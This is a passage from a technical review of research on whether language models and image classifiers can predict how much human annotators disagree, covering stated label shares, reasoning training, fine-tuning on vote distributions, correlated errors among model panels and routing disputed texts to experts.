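| Larger model | 73.3%* | 70%* | 56.7%* |

Asking models to state the distribution of answers, rather than sampling their answers, improved their estimates of both the ranking and the size of the splits. When Llama 3.3 70B answered directly without examples, its variance correlation on hate speech was 0.337 with stated shares and 0.074 with samples. On negative emotions, it was 0.409 with stated shares and 0.043 with samples.

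However, when sampling, Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely human label, so a perfect model would give the same answer every time. The 95% result therefore shows that asking for a share works better than repeatedly asking for the majority label. It does not show how stated shares compare with a model's own labels, which the researchers never asked for. Stated shares were worse at predicting the majority label and did better in only 28% of those comparisons.

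The distances on the high-disagreement set also look less impressive when compared with a constant guess of 50%. Every item there has a yes share between one third and two thirds, so that guess is never wrong by more than 0.167. Only five of the 150 average distances for stated shares are below that figure. Ni and colleagues did not tell the models that they had selected disputed items, so the models had no basis for using this guess. But a method could do well on this set just by predicting more disagreement everywhere.

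### Whether reasoning training harms predictions of disagreement

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training makes the text that earned rewards more probable. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this can concentrate most of a model's probability on a single answer.

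A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model's information suggests that yes is correct with a probability of 0.6. If it answers yes with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1, so the model gets the most reward by always answering yes. A model trained this way might also predict too little disagreement among people, but only if the tendency carries over from mathematics and code to questions about annotators.

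The reasoning models' 18% win rate on the high-disagreement set overstates how much this kind of training harms predictions where people disagree strongly. It is the main reason Ni and colleagues conclude that the harm is significant. The published scores reproduce both this figure and the 40% win rate for variance correlation only if each reasoning model has to beat the better of its ordinary counterpart's two results, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. If all three were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time, so a 40% win rate doesn't indicate a worse ranking.

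Comparing them one pair at a time gives a different picture. On variance correlation, the reasoning models beat direct answers in 36 of 50 comparisons and chain-of-thought answers in 26 of 50. On the high-disagreement set, they beat direct answers about half the time and chain-of-thought answers in only 11 of 50. The averages over all model sizes and datasets, without examples in the prompt, show the same pattern:

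| Kind of reasoning | Variance correlation, random set | Distance, random set | Distance, high-disagreement set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, direct answer | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| Ordinary model, chain-of-thought prompt | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| Reasoning model | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models were at least as good at ranking items, and they were closest to people on the random set. They did worse only on the size of the splits on disputed items, and only when compared with ordinary models that also wrote out their reasoning. The claim that reasoning harms disagreement modelling is therefore too broad.

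The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method. Only the largest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning of this kind. DeepSeek made the four smaller ones by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on text that R1 had written. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, had also been trained with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller distance than its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, in 13 of 20 comparisons on the high-disagreement set, and the smaller reasoning models caused the poor overall result.

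To explain the difference, Ni and colleagues read the answers to the 40 hate speech posts on which R1 and V3 diverged most. R1 tended to assume that all annotators would apply the guidelines alike, while V3 more often considered how people from different backgrounds might react. V3 predicted more disagreement on 87.5% of the posts. This could explain why firm predictions do well on a random set, where people mostly agree, and badly on disputed items. But the 40 posts may not be typical. On the full high-disagreement set for hate speech, the two models' average distances were nearly equal, at 0.206 for R1 without examples and 0.207 for V3 with a chain-of-thought prompt.

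### What written reasoning changes

Chain-of-thought prompts helped ordinary models estimate the size of the splits more than they helped them rank items by disagreement. On average, variance correlation rose only from 0.224 to 0.235, while the distance on disputed items fell from 0.260 to 0.211.

Making the reasoning models think for longer had little effect. When a model was about to finish reasoning, the researchers replaced the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait", once or twice per item. This trick improves results in mathematics, but here neither one nor two extensions significantly improved variance correlation or the distance on disputed items. The only significant improvement was in distance on the random set after one extension.

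Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave ChaosNLI items to seven open reasoning models and recorded the probabilities of the answer options before and after the reasoning. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these probabilities and the 100 human votes on each item fell in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. Divergence often fell even where accuracy got worse. On MNLI, accuracy fell for five of the seven models, and divergence fell for four of those five. For Qwen3-30B, accuracy fell from 69% to 64% and divergence from 0.093 to 0.080.

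So reasoning usually made the size of the models' splits more accurate. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because developers train these models to reason before they answer, and the models could do unusually badly when forced to answer immediately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an accuracy on MNLI of only 44% before reasoning and 67% after it. The study also reports Spearman's rho, but for the order of the answer options within each item, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model rank items by disagreement.

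Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On MNLI, the choice of reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy across combinations of model and text, because models that read the same text nearly always chose the same answer. For divergence, the model reading the text explained 83% of the variation and the text explained 9%. The researchers conclude that reasoning determines the top answer but does little to calibrate the rest of the distribution.

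The second part of that conclusion goes further than the analysis supports. The percentages measure how much of the variation comes from differences between the reasoning texts, not the effect of having reasoning. If every text lowered the divergence by the same amount, the choice of text would explain none of the variation, even though they all helped. Adding another model's reasoning did lower the divergence in nearly all combinations.

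### Examples and model size

Adding five labelled examples did not improve the ranking overall and made estimates of the size of the splits slightly worse. The effect varied widely between datasets. On hate speech, examples improved both variance correlation and distance on the random set in 80% of comparisons. On chatbot preferences, they improved variance correlation in 27% of comparisons and distance in none. On ambiguous emotions, they improved each measure in 13% of comparisons.

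In the hate speech prompt, each example had been called hateful by 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its annotators. Such examples show a model how to use the scale, and perhaps how readily these annotators call something hateful. Five examples may reveal less about preferences between chatbot answers, where the reasons for disagreement can vary from pair to pair. Ni and colleagues could not explain the difference, and tested only one set of examples per dataset, so a different set might have changed the result.

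Larger models were usually better on both measures, but most consistently at predicting the majority label, where performance improved with size in 87% of setups. This fits the survey results, where larger models also better predicted which answers are popular. On chatbot preferences, the variance correlation for direct answers without examples rose from 0.043 at 8 billion parameters to 0.183 at 671 billion. On negative emotions, it was 0.444 for Qwen2.5-32B but 0.208 for DeepSeek-V3, which is about 20 times larger. Variance correlation on negative emotions tended to fall with size in all six combinations of reasoning and examples. Each trend rests on only five models from different families, so differences in training could account for part of it.

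### Fine-tuning on label distributions

Small models trained on human votes ranked items by disagreement better than every prompted model on four of the five datasets. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT and DeBERTa, which have well under a billion parameters, to predict the share of annotators who said yes. They used 2,000 training items for each dataset except chatbot preferences, which had 1,250. The table gives variance correlations on the random set. The middle column shows the best of 30 prompted results, and choosing it after the test favours the prompted models.

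| Dataset | Best prompted model, stated share | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.461 | 0.554 |
| Negative emotions | 0.444 | 0.530 |
| Positive emotions | 0.274 | 0.336 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.183 | 0.289 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.230 | 0.020 |

DeBERTa reached a correlation of 0.554 on hate speech, so noise in the votes does not limit it to the 0.36 or so that prompted models averaged without examples. On chatbot preferences, no model got above 0.230, so we cannot tell whether the votes are too noisy or the models lack the necessary information.

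DeBERTa was also closer to people than the prompted models on the random sets of the same four datasets, so fine-tuning improved both the ranking and the size of the splits there. On chatbot preferences, ModernBERT's variance correlation was 0.003, so it could not rank the items, but its distance from people on the disputed ones was only 0.094, far smaller than any prompted model's. It probably predicted a share near 50% for almost every item.

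These baselines make two changes at once, replacing prompting with fine-tuning and using the full vote shares. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* isolates the effect of the shares. It trains the same small classifiers, built on fixed text or image representations, with either distributions or majority labels and tests them on new items. Training with distributions raised the Pearson entropy correlation from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI and from 0.353 to 0.493 on a set of ambiguous photographs. On politeness ratings, with about seven annotators per text, the correlation rose by 24%.

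The KL divergence from the human votes also fell, by 13% on ChaosNLI and 32% on the photographs, so training on distributions improved both the ranking of items by disagreement and the predicted size of the splits. On ChaosNLI, the correlation was still low and the classifiers were only 55% accurate. Kohli's fully fine-tuned DeBERTa had reached a correlation of 0.48 on ChaosNLI with majority labels alone, so a stronger model can matter more than better labels.

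Pavlovic and colleagues controlled for another possible explanation. Collecting more votes can change an item's majority label, and a model may improve simply because the new label is more accurate. The researchers collected about six new annotations per image for the handwritten and computer-generated digits described earlier. The majority label changed for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the generated ones. They then trained three small networks on four kinds of target:

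- the original labels, which for the generated digits were distributions produced by a computer
- the new majority labels
- label distributions that counted "yes" and "unsure" equally
- label distributions that gave "unsure" half the weight of "yes"

Comparing networks trained on the majority labels with networks trained on the distributions isolates the value of the minority votes, because both kinds of label come from the same people and favour the same digit. The researchers measured the Spearman correlation between a network's confidence and the share of annotators who had been unsure about an image. A strongly negative correlation means the network was less confident where more people were unsure. For LeNet, the most capable network, the correlation on handwritten digits was −0.70 after training on the distributions with half-weighted "unsure" answers and −0.47 after training on majority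 labels. For another network on the generated digits, switching from the distributions to majority labels weakened the correlation from −0.72 to −0.38, and training on the computer's distributions gave −0.10.

Replacing the distributions with majority labels made the networks worse at ranking images by human doubt. But the researchers measured this on the training images, where a network could partly memorise which images had mixed labels. They also measured human doubt as the share of people who were unsure, not as entropy. On new images that people disagreed about, they tested only how well the networks matched the size of the splits. LeNet's KL divergence from the annotators on handwritten digits was 1.66 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on distributions. The networks were tiny and the images simple, so the size of the benefit may be very different for language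 models.

### Training language models to match a split

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to favour a single answer. Arabi and colleagues changed the reward so that Qwen2.5-1.5B would learn to sample from a given distribution. The model answers the same prompt many times, and each answer x earns

reward = 2(q<sub>x</sub> − f<sub>x</sub>)

where q<sub>x</sub> is the target probability of that answer and f<sub>x</sub> is its frequency among the model's other answers. Suppose the target is 70% yes, but 90% of the other answers are yes. Another yes earns 2(0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4, while a no earns 2(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4. Training therefore makes no more common until the answers match the target.

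After training, the model's probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell from 68% to 4%. Its samples also got closer to the target for kinds of distribution that were not in the training data. The best method without training removed only 19% of the error. Training improved the size of the splits, but the prompt described the target, so the experiment did not test whether the model could predict human disagreement.

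Researchers can apply the same idea to human votes. *Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners* (2026) describes a model that labels how voices sound. Its reward compares the share of listeners who chose a label with how often that label appears among the model's other answers. The prompt does not need to contain the votes, so the model has to learn from the voices which ones divide people.

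*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) applies distributional training to ratings of chatbot answers, so the model outputs a distribution of possible ratings for each answer. On HelpSteer2, these distributions were closer to people's repeated ratings than single-number predictions were. They also had several peaks more often for answers that people disagreed about more. These results suggest that the training improves both the predicted amount of disagreement and the ranking of answers by disagreement. However, the second result compares groups of answers, which tests ranking less strongly than a correlation across individual answers would.

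Another approach is to predict each annotator's label separately and then combine the predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the competition that Staliūnaitė and Vlachos entered, which had one task for predicting an item's label distribution and another for predicting each annotator's label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used examples in the prompt to predict individual annotators' labels, then pooled those labels into distributions that were competitive on the first task. With this method, a model can make a firm prediction for every person and still predict a split. However, the method needs earlier labels from the same annotators, and many datasets do not identify who gave each label.

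Generating more predictions from a reasoning model was less successful in the same competition. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that generates several label distributions per item, each with its own reasoning, and tries to select the best. This helps in mathematics but has not yet worked for annotator disagreement. The competition scored predicted distributions by how closely they matched the annotators', so its results mainly measure how well methods predict the size of the splits and do not show which method best ranks items by disagreement.

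## Disagreement among several models

Researchers can also count several models' answers to the same item as votes and calculate the entropy of those votes. If ten of 13 models call a speech emotive and three do not, the vote entropy is 0.78 bits. Researchers can get the votes from a single model too, by rewording the prompt several times and counting each answer as a vote. They then test whether vote entropy is higher for items that people disagree on.

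This design works with models whose developers do not disclose probabilities, but votes don't record each model's confidence. If eight image classifiers each give "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45, all eight vote for "cat". The vote entropy is then zero, although each model's own entropy is 0.99 bits.

### Why models' votes are not independent

Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people would probably also agree more than 33% of the time. But agreement on errors was higher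 between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, including those from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much such overlap reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 MNLI items from ChaosNLI, and Kohli counted a label as an error if it differed from the majority of the 100 human votes. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. If n votes are equally correlated, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)φ times as large as it would be for independent votes, so they are worth only

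n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes. For the nine models this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

This formula also penalises agreement that doesn't come from shared training. People's "errors" are correlated too, because people depart from the majority more often on disputed items. Ten human votes drawn at random for each item counted as 5.8 independent votes by the same formula. Shared difficulty therefore explains some of the overlap between models, but far from all of it.

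Rewording the prompt for all nine models, or reversing the order of the labels, left the panel worth 2.15 to 2.18 votes, but that experiment did not count each wording as a separate voter. *SynthAVE* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It uses 21 judges, which differ in model family or prompt, to assess online product data. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. Another prompt for the same model therefore adds less than a model from another family.

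How well the models' votes reproduce the human label distribution matters more for the entropy test. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the votes of 32 models with the human votes on ChaosNLI. It measured the squared error of the models' label distribution and calculated how many random human votes per item would give the same error. The result was 2.3 votes for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for abductive NLI. Adding an unlimited number of models similar to these 32 would raise the figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

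In Kohli's experiment, the entropy of the nine models' votes correlated with human entropy at a rho of 0.301. In Kohli's earlier study of panel sizes, entropies from three human votes correlated at 0.44 with those from 100. The comparison is rough because the 0.44 is a Pearson correlation on a different mix of items, but it suggests that nine models rank disputed items less well than a few people would.

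### Thirteen models and 14 political science tasks

The largest difference in vote entropy comes from a study of political texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no task from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts per task. Coders decided, for example, whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive language, or whether a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security issue.

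The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded every text without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen models followed the same written instructions, known as a codebook. Seven were open models, from Mistral 7B to Gemma 3 27B, and six were commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers divided the 14 source studies into two groups of seven by how reliably the three people had agreed, after adjusting for chance.

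| Source studies | Texts where coders agreed | Texts where coders split | Mean model entropy, agreed | Mean model entropy, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 565 | 135 | 0.178 | 0.551 |
| Less reliable | 440 | 260 | 0.201 | 0.533 |

With three coders and two labels, human entropy can only be 0 or 0.92 bits, so the comparison is between unanimous and split votes. A panel this small will also miss some disagreement.

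Part of the difference could come from the tasks rather than the texts. In the more reliable group, the coders split on about 2 of the 100 campaign messages but on 42 of the 100 texts about gun control. If the models' entropy was also higher for gun control texts in general, average entropy would be higher for split texts even if it was no higher for disputed gun control texts than for undisputed ones. A separate experiment with 165 crowd workers suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The workers disagreed more about the texts that divided the models, and the relationship was almost as strong after the researchers controlled for differences between tasks.

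The coders were also the people testing the hypothesis, so Nakamura and colleagues checked the result against other people's labels. One check used 100 sentences that four coders from an earlier study had labeled for nostalgia. Here they measured model disagreement by Gini impurity, which for yes-or-no votes is twice the variance. This averaged 0.163 on sentences where most of the original coders agreed and 0.304 where they split evenly. In a similar check with another study's six coders, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

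### Sixty-four prompts as voters

Nakamura and colleagues also tested disagreement between prompts. Their standard prompt had six optional parts, such as a definition of the topic, the classification rules and an instruction to reason step by step. Including or leaving out each part gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 prompts. They gave all 64 to each of the seven open models and calculated the entropy of each model's 64 answers to each text.

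For six of the seven models, this entropy was clearly higher on texts that divided the coders, in both groups of studies. In the more reliable group, it rose from 0.095 to 0.372 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and from 0.170 to 0.321 for Gemma 3 12B. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose entropy was 0.412 where coders agreed and 0.383 where they split. Mistral 7B also agreed least with the coders overall. Its answers changed with the prompt even on clear texts, so the entropy probably reflected the model's trouble with the instructions more than ambiguity in the texts.

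These prompts differ in content as well as wording. When a prompt leaves out the classification rules, a model may answer differently because it has to guess them. These differences are still useful for finding texts whose label depends on the rules. To test wording alone, researchers would need 64 prompts with the same content. *SynthAVE*'s results suggest that the votes would then overlap even more.

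Running the same prompt repeatedly was a less reliable way to identify disputed texts than varying the prompt, because it worked for only three of the seven models.

### Why a large average difference can leave many errors

In the more reliable studies, mean entropy was three times as high for texts the coders disagreed on as for texts they agreed on. These averages are not enough to show that entropy can identify disputed texts, because they do not show how much the two groups overlap.

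The entropies of split and unanimous texts must overlap somewhat. With 13 votes, entropy is 0 if all models agree, 0.39 if one dissents and at least 0.62 if more do. The mean for split texts was 0.551, so at most one model dissented on some of them. The mean for unanimous texts was above zero, so at least one model dissented on some of those.

The overlap could be large. Suppose the models either all agreed on a text or split almost evenly, so that its entropy was always close to 0 or 1. To produce the reported means, they would have to split on 17.8% of the 565 unanimous texts and 55.1% of the 135 split texts:

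| | Models split | Models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Coders split | 74 | 61 |
| Coders agree | 101 | 464 |

If a project sent people every text on which the models split, they would review 175 texts. The coders had disagreed on only 74 of these (42%), and the project would miss another 61 texts on which they had disagreed. This is still much better than choosing texts at random, since the coders disagreed on only 19% of all the texts. The correlation between model entropy and human entropy in this table is 0.34, similar to many of the weak correlations in studies of single models.

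The real distribution is less extreme, and the real correlation may be higher or lower than 0.34. A threefold difference in means alone is not evidence that model disagreement predicts human disagreement better than those studies found. Spearman's rho across the texts, or the share of disputed texts among those with the highest model entropy, would allow a proper comparison.

### Eight image classifiers

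Image classifiers provide a parallel with item-level results. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* tests eight classifiers from three families. None of them is a language model, and the researchers trained them on a single label per image. They used two test sets:

- CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 51 people.
- FER+ has 3,572 pictures of faces, with up to ten people labelling the expression on each.

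The table gives Spearman's rho with human entropy.

| Measure of model uncertainty | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single model, range | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Average of the eight models' entropies | 0.363 | 0.572 |
| Entropy of the eight votes | 0.315 | 0.421 |

Averaging the eight entropies gave a slightly higher correlation than the best single model. Counting votes gave a lower correlation, which on FER+ was barely higher than the worst single model's. All eight models agreed on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10H images, so the vote entropy was zero for those images and could not rank them. Using probabilities is better than counting votes when probabilities are available.

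The researchers put more emphasis on how often the models agreed while people did not:

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Models unanimous, people split | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, models split | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People and models both split | 13.9% | 38.5% |

They treat the 50.4% and 33.5% as critical failures, in which the models' agreement hides an ambiguity that people can see. But 51 people are much less likely to be unanimous than eight models, because one person's slip is enough to make an image count as disputed.

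A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are no ambiguous images, and every voter, human or model, independently strays from the obvious label 2% of the time. The chance that nobody strays is

0.98<sup>51</sup> = 35.7% for the people and 0.98<sup>8</sup> = 85.1% for the models.

The observed figures for CIFAR-10H were 35.7% and 83.5%. On about 55% of the images in this imaginary dataset (0.851 × 0.643), the models would be unanimous while people split. This is more than the 50.4% observed, so that figure is not evidence that the models were more certain than people or missed real ambiguity.

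The calculation does not show that people's dissenting votes on CIFAR-10H were all slips, because some of the images may be ambiguous and the models may have missed many of those. To find out, researchers could repeatedly draw eight of the 51 human votes on each image and compare these smaller panels with the eight models.

Panel size matters much less on FER+. The eight models were unanimous on 56.3% of the faces, as would be expected if each strayed from the common answer about 6.9% of the time. Ten people who strayed at the same rate would be unanimous on about 49%, but the human annotators were actually unanimous on 28.0%, so people did disagree with one another more than the models did.

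The correlations do not depend on the cut-off between unanimous and split votes, so the unequal panels do not undermine them in the same way. The calculation also does not explain away the link between model and human disagreement. The models split on 7% of the CIFAR-10H images where people were unanimous and 22% of those where people were not. If all votes strayed independently, these rates would be equal. Human disagreement was more likely when the models disagreed, so the researchers go too far in calling the models' unanimity uninformative about ambiguity. However, most of the images that divided people did not divide the models.

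### Sending experts the disputed cases

Disagreement between models is an imperfect signal, but it can help a project decide which texts experts should read. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using it to find unclear texts and improve the codebook. They also advise leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another, since a weak model may disagree because it cannot follow the instructions.

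To test the idea, five subject specialists labelled texts from two of the paper's 14 tasks. For each task, they labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. This is direct evidence that disagreement between models can point to texts that divide experts, although it comes from only 40 texts at the two extremes.

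He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used the signal in a real project on mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook with 29 kinds of tutoring move. The researchers had six models from different companies apply the first version of this codebook to 6,595 things tutors had said. They used models from different companies because switching companies had changed the labels much more than asking models to imitate particular experts.

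The researchers then selected 120 contested cases. The experts labelled each one and explained their choice without seeing the models' answers, which took each expert about three hours. Another model then used the explanations to rewrite the codebook. With the rewritten codebook, the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of 4,032 other cases, compared with 53.4% with the first version and 57.8% with the version the experts had finished after six months.

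The result does not show that three hours can replace six months, because the experts had already completed the long project when they explained the 120 cases. It also does not show how much the choice of cases helped, because the researchers did not test a codebook based on explanations of randomly chosen cases, which might also have improved the models' labels.

He and colleagues compared disagreement among three models with the accuracy of the majority label on 825 cases, and accuracy fell as disagreement rose. Part of that drop is automatic, because when three models give three different labels, at least two must be wrong. The study did not test whether the models disagreed about the same cases as the experts. Its correct answers were labels the experts had agreed on after discussion, so they do not show where the experts had first disagreed. The experts had labelled the cases separately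 before each discussion, so if the project kept those first labels, the researchers could compare them with the models' vote entropy.
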